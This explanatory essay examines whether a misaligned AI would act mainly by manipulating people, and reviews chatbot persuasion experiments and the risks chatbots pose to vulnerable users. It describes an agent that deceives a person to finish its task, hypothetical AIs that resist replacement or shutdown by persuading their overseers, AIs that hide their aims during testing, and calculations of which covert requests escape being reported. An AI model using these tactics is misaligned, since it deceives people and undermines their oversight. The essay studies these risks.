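# Human manipulation as a route to harm by misaligned AI, and what chatbot-linked suicides show

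## What it means for an AI to act through people

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. It produces only text, but text has physical effects whenever somebody acts on it. If a parent cooks a chatbot's recipe for a child who is allergic to one of the ingredients, the child falls ill. Newer systems, called AI agents, can also run code, send email and make purchases, but they still can't do many things until a person unlocks a door, signs a form or approves a change.

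Researchers worry about this route for two reasons. One is that people who are lonely, ill or in crisis confide in chatbots, and some have died by suicide after long exchanges, though this does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The other is that AI systems might come to pursue goals nobody gave them, and might find people easier to influence than machines. The two worries are discussed in the same terms, which causes much of the confusion between them.

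### Misaligned AI and social engineering

A misaligned AI pursues, or behaves as if it pursues, goals that its developers and users did not intend. For example, developers might want an AI homework tutor to teach fractions but train it on how satisfied pupils say they are. Pupils like getting the answers, so the tutor learns to provide them, which makes it slightly misaligned even though it has no malice.

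The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, calls this kind of failure goal misspecification, meaning that the goal used in training poorly matched the one the developers intended. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from its training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

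*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats alignment as relative to a particular party's intentions, so a system can be aligned to its developer and still leave its users with less control. For example, an app that keeps a lonely person talking until three in the morning may be doing what its maker wants. The "as if" in the definition means that words like "goal" and "try" describe patterns in what a system does. They leave open whether it has any experiences.

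Social engineering means getting a person to do something by deceiving or pressuring them, instead of acting directly on machines or objects. In the standard example, a caller claims to be from the IT department and asks an employee for a password. If the employee reads it out, the caller doesn't need to break the encryption.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the broadest term and covers any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication, such as recommending a dentist to a friend. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, add in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) that a person can at least in theory resist persuasion. This separates it from coercion, which works through threats or incentives nobody could refuse.

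El-Sayed and colleagues then divide persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the quality or independence of the person's decision. A fitness coach who explains what exercise does for the heart is using rational persuasion, while one who shames the client's body is using manipulation. They concede that the two are hard to separate in practice, since a coach may well do both in the same session.

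Deception is a form of manipulation that plants a false belief, but other forms, such as guilt trips, can work on somebody who believes nothing false. Some manipulation operates outside a person's awareness, and some stirs up a fear or desire that the person notices but follows against their own judgement. But not all appeals to feeling are manipulative, because feelings are often relevant to a decision.

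Other papers relate manipulation to persuasion differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats them as overlapping categories, while *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reserves "persuasion" for open appeals to conscious deliberation, which excludes manipulation. The labels themselves matter little, but readers told that a chatbot is "highly persuasive" should ask whether it used honest argument or manipulation, though many experiments cannot distinguish the two. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studies manipulation specifically but still calls its measure of success "persuasive efficacy", because both honest and manipulative messages can change a participant's mind.

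Intent is harder to deal with, because philosophers often define manipulation as something a person does on purpose, which fits a chatbot badly. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid this problem by defining manipulative *outputs* and asking how those outputs are likely to affect the reader's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues updated the scheme two years later and restored the word "deliberately". The earlier wording seems more useful for chatbots, because an observer can call a message manipulative without first settling what, if anything, the system was aiming at.

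### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

Manipulation can harm people in two ways. Process harm is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves. Outcome harm is harm that results from the changed belief or action. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always causes process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests.

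Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If an app makes its user feel so guilty that she goes for a walk, and the walk does her good, that is process harm with a good outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the reverse case, in which an AI offers honest reasons for a healthier diet and the user develops an eating disorder. Outcome harm also depends heavily on the user. The same advice to count calories can help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Because developers can't foresee everyone who will read a model's output, those who test a model before release tend to look at process, which they can judge from the output itself.

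Article 5 of the EU's AI Act requires more than process harm. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (2025), it bans the sale or use of an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these aim at, or result in, a serious impairment of people's ability to make informed decisions, and if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to. The ban applies even if no human intended the manipulation.

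### Three situations that people run together

In the simplest case, **a person uses an AI to manipulate someone else**. For example, a scammer might have a chatbot write messages to a pensioner that appear to come from her bank. The scammer chose the goal, and the AI may only be following instructions. This kind of misuse would still be possible if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

**A chatbot may also harm its own user without anyone, including the system itself, intending it.** For example, a man in low spirits might write that his friends have dropped him. The chatbot sympathetically agrees, evening after evening, and he stops answering their calls. Nobody planned this, but someone may have had a related goal, such as getting users to spend more time in the app. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists commercial incentives and default settings as an influence problem in their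 own right, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several studies in which products built to hold users' attention fostered dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

Lastly, **an AI may manipulate people to reach a goal of its own**. An agent due for replacement, for example, might talk a technician into postponing the switch. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a real event close to this in July 2026. An agent under test at the institute tried to deceive a real person in order to finish its task, without being told to. It failed, and the institute says unusually permissive conditions partly enabled the behaviour. The institute had set the goal and the agent chose only the means, whereas in a full example nobody would have chosen the goal either.

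All three situations depend on the same capability, producing text that changes what people think and do, so an experiment on that capability bears on all of them. They differ in what causes the system to influence people. One possible cause is what *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls propensity, a system's tendency to use a capability in ways that undermine human control. A swindler's chatbot needs no such propensity, and the lonely man's chatbot can do harm without one. The success of AI-written scams is therefore not evidence that AI systems intend to harm anyone, and the absence of such intent does not show that a chatbot is safe to confide in.

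### Chatbots, companions and vulnerable users

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, they expose a model to a huge amount of text, and it learns to continue a passage plausibly. The resulting base model has picked up how people explain, console, flatter and threaten. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that a model may reproduce manipulative strategies from this text without being instructed to. Developers then refine the model by training it on selected examples and by rewarding answers that match human preferences and penalising those that do not. Finally, they add the chat window, filters for harmful content and sometimes tools such as web search.

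Training rewards answers that people rate well, and nobody needs to write down "look after this person" at any stage. The rating is a stand-in for the user's good, much as the pupils' satisfaction was in the tutor's case. One result is a tendency to agree with the user.

A companion chatbot is one that its makers offer as a friend, partner or fictional character for users to form an emotional relationship with. Replika is a well-known example, and such apps have attracted tens of millions of users. General-purpose assistants can play the same role for someone who confides in them daily, so the category describes how companies sell a product better than how people use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that advice may carry more emotional weight from a system the user regards as a trusted confidant than from an impersonal tool. The same review concludes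 that manipulative patterns in companion apps are a design choice, noting that one app, Flourish, lacked the kind it discusses.

A conversation also differs from a leaflet or a television advertisement. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a system can adjust its messages to each reply, and that a long conversation lets influence build up in steps too small to notice. Hardly anyone else reads the exchange, so there is usually no friend to object partway through.

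A user is vulnerable when age, illness, isolation or crisis makes harmful influence more likely or its results worse. An isolated person may be easier to sway. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research in which human-like appeals worked especially well on people seeking social connection. Someone in acute distress may be no easier to sway than anyone else, yet be harmed far more by one bad answer. Regulators tend to define vulnerability by group. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*, names children, people with disabilities and people in precarious social or economic situations. But the timing of a message also affects how susceptible a person is, and a user who belongs to none of these groups may be in serious trouble a few months later. Adolescents feature in much of the public concern, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* finds that few studies have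 followed the same adolescents over time.

### Two questions, and what could answer them

How far do chatbots steer vulnerable people towards harm? And would manipulation be the main route by which a misaligned AI acted?

The second question is how much persuasion matters compared with other capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion among seven capabilities relevant to a loss of human control over AI. The others include a system's ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans autonomously and copy itself to other computers. Even if AI systems were shown to be extremely persuasive, that would not show that persuasion matters more than the rest, because a system that could break into a computer unaided might have no reason to manipulate the administrator.

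Ethics limits what experiments can contribute to either question. Researchers may not push volunteers towards serious harm, so experiments exclude the worst outcomes by design. As proxies for harm, Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief and willingness to commit to an action or some money, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. A randomised experiment can establish that messages caused a change in its participants, and how large that change was, over the time the study lasted. In field studies, researchers come closer to the conditions that matter by observing people in ordinary life, where they have more at stake and hear from others. But researchers have less control in the field, and cause is harder to prove unless they can assign people at random.

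Tests of AI models without human participants can measure how often a model *tries* to manipulate, but not efficacy, meaning how often people change their beliefs or behaviour as a result, because simulated users may not respond as real people would. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict their success. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good conduct in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

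Case and court records follow one real person, sometimes over months. They can establish what a chatbot wrote and when, and a single well-documented case is enough to show that such exchanges happen. But they don't show how common the exchanges are, or what the person would have done without the chatbot. A lawsuit's complaint is also only one side's allegation until a court has tested it. Usage data help with frequency, since a company can count how many conversations show signs of crisis or dependence, but they usually don't include what the user does after closing the app.

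AI systems more capable than today's can't yet be observed, so researchers have to rely more on theoretical argument. Such argument can show what a misaligned AI would have reason to do, given certain abilities and obstacles. Only the other methods can establish whether a particular system has those abilities and how hard the obstacles are to overcome.

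## The argument that a misaligned AI would work mainly by manipulating people

The agent that talks a technician into postponing its replacement is one instance of a broader argument that writers on AI risk have made. The argument has four premises:

1. A misaligned AI starts with language and few physical means.
2. People hold the access, money and authority that it lacks.
3. Persuasion scales cheaply, because one system can hold thousands of conversations at once.
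4. People are easier to influence than well-secured machines are to break into.

If all four hold, the argument goes, a misaligned AI would get most of what it aimed at by manipulating people.

People's control of access and money shows only that the AI would need people somewhere, as a new employee would. The claim that it would work mainly through people depends on the comparison between people and machines. Even together, the four premises support only persuasion in general, which includes honest argument. To conclude that the AI would manipulate people, the argument must also assume that they would refuse if they understood the AI's aim. That's plausible for a misaligned AI, but it applies only to people who would learn of the aim and mind it. A courier, for example, will deliver a parcel without being lied to about its purpose.

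### From the boxed AI to the trusted assistant

The first premise is most literally true of a "boxed" AI, a system sealed inside a computer with a text channel to one human gatekeeper. People who favoured this precaution often thought that the gatekeeper could simply keep saying no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, disagreed and tested this in two role-plays in March and July 2002. He played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper would receive $10 in one game and $20 in the other for keeping the AI in the box.

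The gatekeepers in the first two games both let the AI out. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games, of which he won the first and lost the next two, for a total of three wins in five. The players agreed to reveal only the outcome, so nobody else can check what worked.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules he wrote up after the second game also favour the AI in ways that real life might not. The gatekeeper may not leave early or consult friends, and alone decides whether to release the AI. Other rules restrict the AI player, such as the ban on offering the gatekeeper real money. Every gatekeeper also knew the other player was a person. The games do count against the claim that people are safe if they can't imagine what would persuade them, but they don't show how often a real guard, with colleagues and a supervisor, would give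 in.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. One is social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer what people and institutions do. The others are improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilisation can manage together, so being more persuasive than a good salesman would not be enough.

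Bostrom's list includes hacking as another way to escape human control and money as another way to get things done, and it doesn't put manipulation first. The guide also notes that an AI with strong research skills could build the social skills it lacked, so it might start out clumsy in conversation and improve. But takeover stories from this tradition do tend to include at least one human helper, typically someone paid or tricked into running a physical errand. Ordinary swindlers find such helpers every day, so an AI wouldn't need a superpower for that step.

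Later writers considered the manipulation of whole populations as well as of a single guard. Advertisers and political campaigns already test messages and select audiences, and language models can do both faster while also talking with the people they target. On this view, even small gains in persuasion matter, because software that made a campaigner's requests 30% more likely to succeed could change who wins an election if it were used across a country. Such software could also make the public worse at judging evidence, including evidence that an AI was misbehaving.

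*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from before the release of ChatGPT, argues that persuasion had been limited because mass media don't adapt to individuals, and the friends and spouses who do can reach only a few people. An AI companion, tutor or assistant could adapt constantly to each person while reaching millions. *Artificial Influence* (2023) also predicts that systems that form continuing relationships with users will become more persuasive, and adds that a system may persuade people even if nobody designed it to.

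Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, brought the idea to a much larger audience in October 2023, when he posted that he expected AI to surpass people at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post. Fox News' *Artificial intelligence can minimize hackers' damage to critical infrastructure* (2023) noted that Altman did not say what these outcomes might be.

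The order in which abilities are forecast to arrive matters more than how persuasive AI is forecast to become. An AI that became a superb persuader while still mediocre at everything else would rely mainly on persuasion because it had no other route. If programming skill came first, the AI might already have a way into the computers by the time it could persuade people.

Two years later, Altman worried about AI models that "accidentally take over the world". He was speaking to the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). In his scenario, huge numbers of people talk to one model, which keeps learning from them and subtly convinces them of something without intending to. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Altman's scenario involves no plan, so it lends little support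 to the claim that a misaligned AI would *choose* manipulation as a means to its ends.

### How persuasive would the AI have to be?

"Superpersuasion" can mean anything from selling more cars to controlling somebody's limbs, and people who argue over whether it is possible often mean different things by the word. An informal scale from online discussion of AI risk separates these meanings.

| Level | What the AI could get people to do | Main reason for doubt |
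|---|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Accept a well-supported explanation, but less than a friend or a good salesman could get | None, since chatbots already manage this |
| 2. Ordinary human | As much as a determined acquaintance or the best salesman at a local car dealer could get | People often give way because they get something in return |
| 3. Charismatic leader | Devote themselves to a cause they would not otherwise have chosen | Famous leaders owed much to their moment, and to crowds and broadcasts |
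| 4. "Hypnotic" | Follow appeals of that strength, fitted to each of a great many people; or, in a stronger version, act far out of character for reasons nobody can explain | Tailoring may add little beyond a hundred or so types of person, and hypnosis seems to need a willing subject |
| 5. Arbitrary control | Make any movement the body is capable of | A conversation may carry too little information to predict and steer a brain |

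An AI doesn't reach the bottom of this table just by being very intelligent. A brilliant chess program will lose to a mediocre player if it has to start with half its pieces, and an AI that can only send text may be similarly handicapped. Some skills also have a low ceiling. Nobody, however clever, can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom *Superintelligence 8* quotes, makes a related point about power in general. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence would be to people what people are to mice. Davis asks what follows if it would be more like an elephant to a mouse, since an elephant has the bigger brain but no such control over mice.

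The argument for manipulation doesn't need the bottom rows, though. Some of its defenders say a slight edge over the best human persuaders would be enough, because human persuaders have already taken over countries. An AI would not have to become a dictator itself, because it could help many ambitious people at once, drop those who got nowhere and put more effort into the rest. It could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. Or it could concentrate on a few people with unusual leverage, such as the head of an AI company whose models write software for everybody else.

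This reply shows that one can take the worry seriously without believing in magic words, but it is weaker as a forecast. Histories mostly cover the agitators who succeeded, and for each of them, many others with similar gifts ended up in prison or obscurity. Those who succeeded also had parties, soldiers and offices behind them. Rivals for power also react when a newcomer starts to gain it. An AI could back more candidates than any human patron, but each additional candidate is another person who might reveal its involvement.

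*Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that there are easy tricks for manipulating people. Over many generations, people who could manipulate others did well and people who fell for manipulation did badly, so whatever resistance could evolve probably has. The essay applies this argument to short encounters with someone the listener has no reason to trust. It predicts much larger effects from long acquaintance, and defines strong and mild persuasion accordingly. In the strong case, a person is told in advance that the AI may lie and may fake video, talks to it for as long as they like, and has an even chance of trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. In a milder case, a person uses an AI companion for some months, and it comes to influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. In another mild case, an assistant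 is so reliable on everyday matters that the person also relies on it where they can't check.

The essay put the chance of the strong case at 15% and of each mild case at 30%, but called these numbers "very made-up". Each is the chance that the ability arrives at least a year before AI can make strategic plans over long periods. Someone certain that superpersuasion will arrive could still give a low number if they expected AI capable of such planning to follow within months.

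Writers also disagree about whether developers could train such an ability. *Risks from AI persuasion* calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which people would report their views. That is plenty of data, but the essay concedes that what people say just after a chat is a poor guide to what they will do a month later. Programming is easier to train in this respect because a computer can run the code to check whether it works.

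### Advisers, trade and people who walk away

Governments already have persuasive advisers whose interests differ from their own. A defence expert may exaggerate threats, and an economist may favour a pet theory. Ministers sometimes listen to them too much, but few democracies have collapsed as a result. If a misaligned AI is roughly another such adviser, it will do some damage but will not determine much of what happens.

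*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* replies that this comparison, like the popular picture of a salesman, leaves out the reason people would believe the AI, which is that it had usually been right. The essay imagines a politician whose AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. The chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think-tank report shows that the adviser has a poor record, and constituents send angry emails. The same AI is in some way behind all of this. When the politician asks for the other side of the case, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. The politician remembers ignoring a warning about an infrastructure bill and suffering badly for it, so this time they listen.

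The essay claims only that the AI could make people believe something slightly crazy that fits with what they already think, not that 1+1=3. It explicitly assumes that the AI far surpasses people at remote work, is trying hard to deceive, and faces no special safeguards. A human adviser rarely has comparable reach, because a minister also reads other people's reports and hears from the adviser's rivals.

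A good rejoinder is that persuasive skill explains little of the AI's influence in this story. The politician gives way because the AI is competent and checking its advice is slow. It could write stiff, charmless prose and still get its way. If so, the danger is that people hand over their judgement, and better defences against rhetoric would not help much. The lie about the adviser is still manipulation, but it works only because the politician had long relied on the AI.

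Another objection is that much of what looks like persuasion is trade. The car salesman has a car, the employer has wages, and a friend who asks a favour has done favours before. A boxed AI has none of these, and if exchange accounts for most human influence, eloquence alone won't give it much. Defenders can answer that the AI could offer useful advice, or company to a lonely person. An AI with money could also pay people, and a commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that with ample funds and human-level social skill, it could get researchers' help without superhuman manipulation.

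Some people defend the idea of superpersuasion by counting bribery and blackmail as forms of it. This makes the claim easier to believe but less informative, because if "persuasion" includes every way of getting people to do things, the premise that persuasion works has almost no content. El-Sayed and colleagues rightly separate persuasion from coercion, and a bribe is more like a purchase than an argument.

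People can also end a conversation, compare experiences with others and report what happened. Someone who dislikes what a chatbot is telling them can close the laptop, and that is easier than cutting off a close relative. Prisons hold many persuasive people, but hardly any talk their way out, because no single guard can decide to release them.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* doubts that the truth would come out easily. It gives the example of tobacco executives, who kept saying that smoking was safe despite attempts to correct them. If an AI also chooses what its user reads, the user may never see a correction. A rival AI might expose the lie, but only if it was in a position to notice and wasn't colluding with the first. Even then, a politician who saw two trusted systems contradict each other might give up on working out which was right.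 The essay also predicts that people who distrust their AI will work more slowly and lose out to those who trust theirs.

These are fair points about an AI that people already rely on for information, but they don't apply to the AI in the first premise. That AI has little besides language, and it must still make first contact with people who have phones, colleagues and other sources of news. For that AI, the risk of being reported may matter more than the chance of persuading someone.

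### What happens when an AI approaches a thousand people

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that an AI approaches 1,000 people to get them to do something they shouldn't, such as copying a file out of a company. Each person has a 1% chance of helping and a 1% chance of reporting the approach, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's.

On average, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 people help. Each person has a 0.99 chance of not reporting, so the chance that nobody reports is 0.99^1000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. If the reporting chance drops to 0.01% and nothing else changes, ten people still help on average, but the chance that nobody reports rises to 0.9999^1000, or about 90%.

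So the number of helpers grows in proportion to the number of approaches, while the chance of secrecy shrinks exponentially. If each person approached has a 1% chance of reporting the AI, doubling the approaches to 2,000 gives it 20 helpers on average but cuts the chance that nobody reports it to about two in a billion. The third premise is right that sending another message costs almost nothing, but each message also goes to someone who could report it, and that risk does not fall as computing gets cheaper.

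Better persuasion helps the AI much less than lowering the chance that each person reports it. If each person's chance of helping rises from 1% to 2%, the AI can get its ten helpers from 500 approaches. The chance that nobody reports it is then about 0.7%, which is much higher than before but still very low.

The AI's chance of success also depends on how many helpers it needs. Suppose it approaches people one at a time until it has enough, and each person has a 1% chance of helping and a 1% chance of reporting it, and otherwise ignores it. It then has a 50% chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance (0.5^10) of finding ten. A plan that needs one careless administrator is therefore much more dangerous than one that needs a secret movement, even if the AI is equally persuasive in both.

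People's choices are correlated, and this can help the AI. For example, its approach might seem suspicious, so that each person has a 1% chance of reporting it, or harmless, so that each has a 0.01% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, the chance that none of 1,000 people reports it is about 45%. If people decided independently with the same average chance of reporting, that chance would be less than 1%. An AI might also choose its targets instead of writing to people at random, and lonely or resentful people may be both more likely to help and less likely to tell anyone.

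A report also has to reach someone who believes it and can act on it. Email fraudsters keep operating despite constant reports, because many of them work out of reach of their victims' police and most complaints lead nowhere. An AI that still runs on its developer's servers is easier to stop, since one credible report could lead the developer to shut it down. If it had copied itself to computers the developer didn't control, reports would be less likely to stop it, as with the fraudsters.

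All this gives a misaligned AI a reason to avoid dramatic persuasion. People report pleas to betray an employer more often than requests to restart a server or forward a document. The requests that serve the AI best are ones nobody would think to report, and many of those need no psychological pressure.

### Machines, robots, authority and wages

**Direct action on computers** is the obvious alternative to manipulation for a system that is itself software. It could exploit a flaw, steal a password or misuse permissions it already has. A flaw in a common program can be exploited on every computer that runs the same version, while an argument that sways one administrator may fail on the next. A person being manipulated may also become uneasy and tell a colleague. On the other hand, computers keep logs, and once defenders find a flaw they can fix it on millions of machines, whereas they have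 no similar way to make people less gullible.

The fourth premise compares people with *well-secured* machines, and many machines are not well secured. The comparison also depends on an AI's skills, so the premise might hold for one system and fail for its successor. Attackers often combine manipulation with hacking, for example by phoning an employee to get a password.

A misaligned AI could use robots to act in the physical world, but robots need factories, spare parts and electricity, and people currently own and maintain nearly all of these. Fine manual work has also been difficult to automate. Robots are therefore a poor way to begin, though an AI that aimed to do without people would eventually need them. It could get them by convincing people that AI is safe and that they should build robots faster, so this route could also start with manipulation.

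**People may also hand over authority willingly.** Altman said on Conversations with Tyler that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. He expected a sizeable division of the company to be mostly run by AI within a few years. According to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in January 2026 to put leading AI models on every network in the department, including classified ones. Competition and convenience were enough to motivate both plans without any persuasion by an AI.

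A misaligned AI on this route would mostly need to be useful and wait. It might have to deceive people by hiding its aims while they tested it, but that is a smaller task than changing anyone's mind about the world. Altman thinks people trust other people more than AI, even where they shouldn't, and that this could slow the transfer. An AI might then have a reason to persuade people to trust it more, though impressive results would probably win their trust anyway.

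**Paid labour** is the most ordinary route. People do errands for strangers every day, often without asking why. An AI with a payment account could hire a courier, a programmer or a lawyer, and a worker who saw nothing odd in the job would have nothing to report. However, the AI would have to earn or steal the money, and a bank could freeze the account. The AI might also have to lie about who the client is. That would be a small amount of manipulation, but the worker would be doing the job mainly for the pay.

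So in principle, manipulation is most useful to a misaligned AI when its plan needs a particular person's consent, that person would refuse if they understood what they were agreeing to, and the AI can't bypass them with money or a software flaw. One example is an overseer deciding whether to switch off a suspect system. The AI could more easily buy or take the other things its plan requires, such as errands and computing power.

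*Risks from AI persuasion* comes to a similar view. It says that manipulation becomes "just one tool" for gaining power once AI can plan strategically better than people. It suggests that about a quarter of the scenarios in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe would involve persuasion across a whole society, while almost all would involve some deception. These estimates are a single author's guesses, and they predate most of the evidence on what AI systems do. But they separate two claims that the four-premise argument conflates: that a misaligned AI would deceive somebody at some point, which is easy to believe, and that manipulating people would be most of what it did, which is much harder to show.

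## Laboratory experiments on how far chatbots change minds and actions

The argument that a misaligned AI would work mainly through people depends on AI being good at changing minds. Researchers have tested this in online experiments with more than 100,000 participants in all. They told the models to persuade, so the results show how well models can persuade people when asked, but not whether they would try to unprompted.

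### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people to support free bus travel. Participants first rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a chatbot that argues for free buses or one that chats about pets, and everyone rates the policy again. If the final ratings average 62 in the bus group and 50 in the pet group, the effect is 12 percentage points. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should have been similar beforehand, so the conversation is the most likely explanation for the difference.

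An effect of 12 points is an average shift, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 12 points, or a fifth might have moved by 60 and the rest not at all. Relative figures can also mislead, because a chatbot that is "27% more persuasive" than another may have moved people by 10.6 points instead of 8.3.

Studies also differ in their comparison groups. Some use a neutral chat like the one about pets, and one gives its comparison group one-sided reading material. Others expose every participant to persuasion and compare ratings before and after the chat. Comparing results within a study is therefore much safer than comparing them across studies, where a chatbot with a 12-point effect isn't necessarily more persuasive than one with a 9-point effect.

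### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who had a record of persuading others. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The comparison group had a neutral chat with an AI.

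The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They offered the best performers in most groups prizes of up to £1,000. They also let the debaters choose the policies and paid them to research the issues.

| Human persuaders | Background | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | No selection or preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected online workers | Top performers among 1,154 entrants to a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
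| 56 elite debaters | All semi-finalists or better at a major international competition, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 | 5.9 |

When the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect separately, no person's effect exceeded the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

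The coaching tool let debaters question the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their improvement of about one point was too small to distinguish from chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. It normally replied in under a second with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made some AI models wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

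That suggests the AI won by writing more in the time available, not through special insight into what persuades people. This is still an advantage, since nobody outside an experiment has to slow an AI down. But it may not carry over to a phone call, because 294 words take about two minutes to say aloud and the listener can interrupt. The researchers also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, as might someone the listener already knows and trusts.

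These results put AI above the ordinary human level on the informal scale of persuasiveness, for typed arguments about policy. But a lead of four to six points over experts is far from the hold a charismatic leader has over followers, and the study didn't ask participants to devote themselves to anything.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked about Save the Children with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. More people gave after talking with the AI, and those who gave donated more.

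This is better evidence than a rating, because giving cost the participants money. But the amount was a small part of a bonus they had only just received, and few people would think hard about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect among those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, its participants received another £1, and neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. The small effect that remained from the policy discussions makes it less likely that people had merely told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear.

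### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

An earlier study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. People who talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, changed their views 41% more than people who read a single 200-word message from it.

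Further training could also make chatbots much more persuasive. In one method, researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the reader's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of two open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It made the smaller one at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points for commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively.

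Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, which the researchers attribute to changes in OpenAI's training. They estimate that building a model with 100 times the computing power would add slightly less than that. They also estimate that training after the initial stage increases persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that better instructions increase it by up to 27%.

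Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party as well. The small effect counts against the fear that an AI would find the one argument each person can't resist. However, months of private conversation could reveal more than a short profile, and even the chatbots without a profile could respond to what people wrote.

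The most effective instruction was to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which worked better than telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is the main evidence that AI persuasion works through **information density**, the number of checkable claims in a conversation.

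The chatbots could persuade people with inaccurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The reward model likewise made the open-source models more persuasive and slightly less accurate. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than a source of persuasion, because telling one model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

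The researchers also estimated the results of combining the most effective training and instructions. The average effect would be about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

The contest with the debaters also supports the information account. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues also found larger effects in groups whose persuaders made more claims, among humans as well as AI. But slowing the AI also changed the length and timing of its messages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of inaccurate claims they read had almost no connection with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

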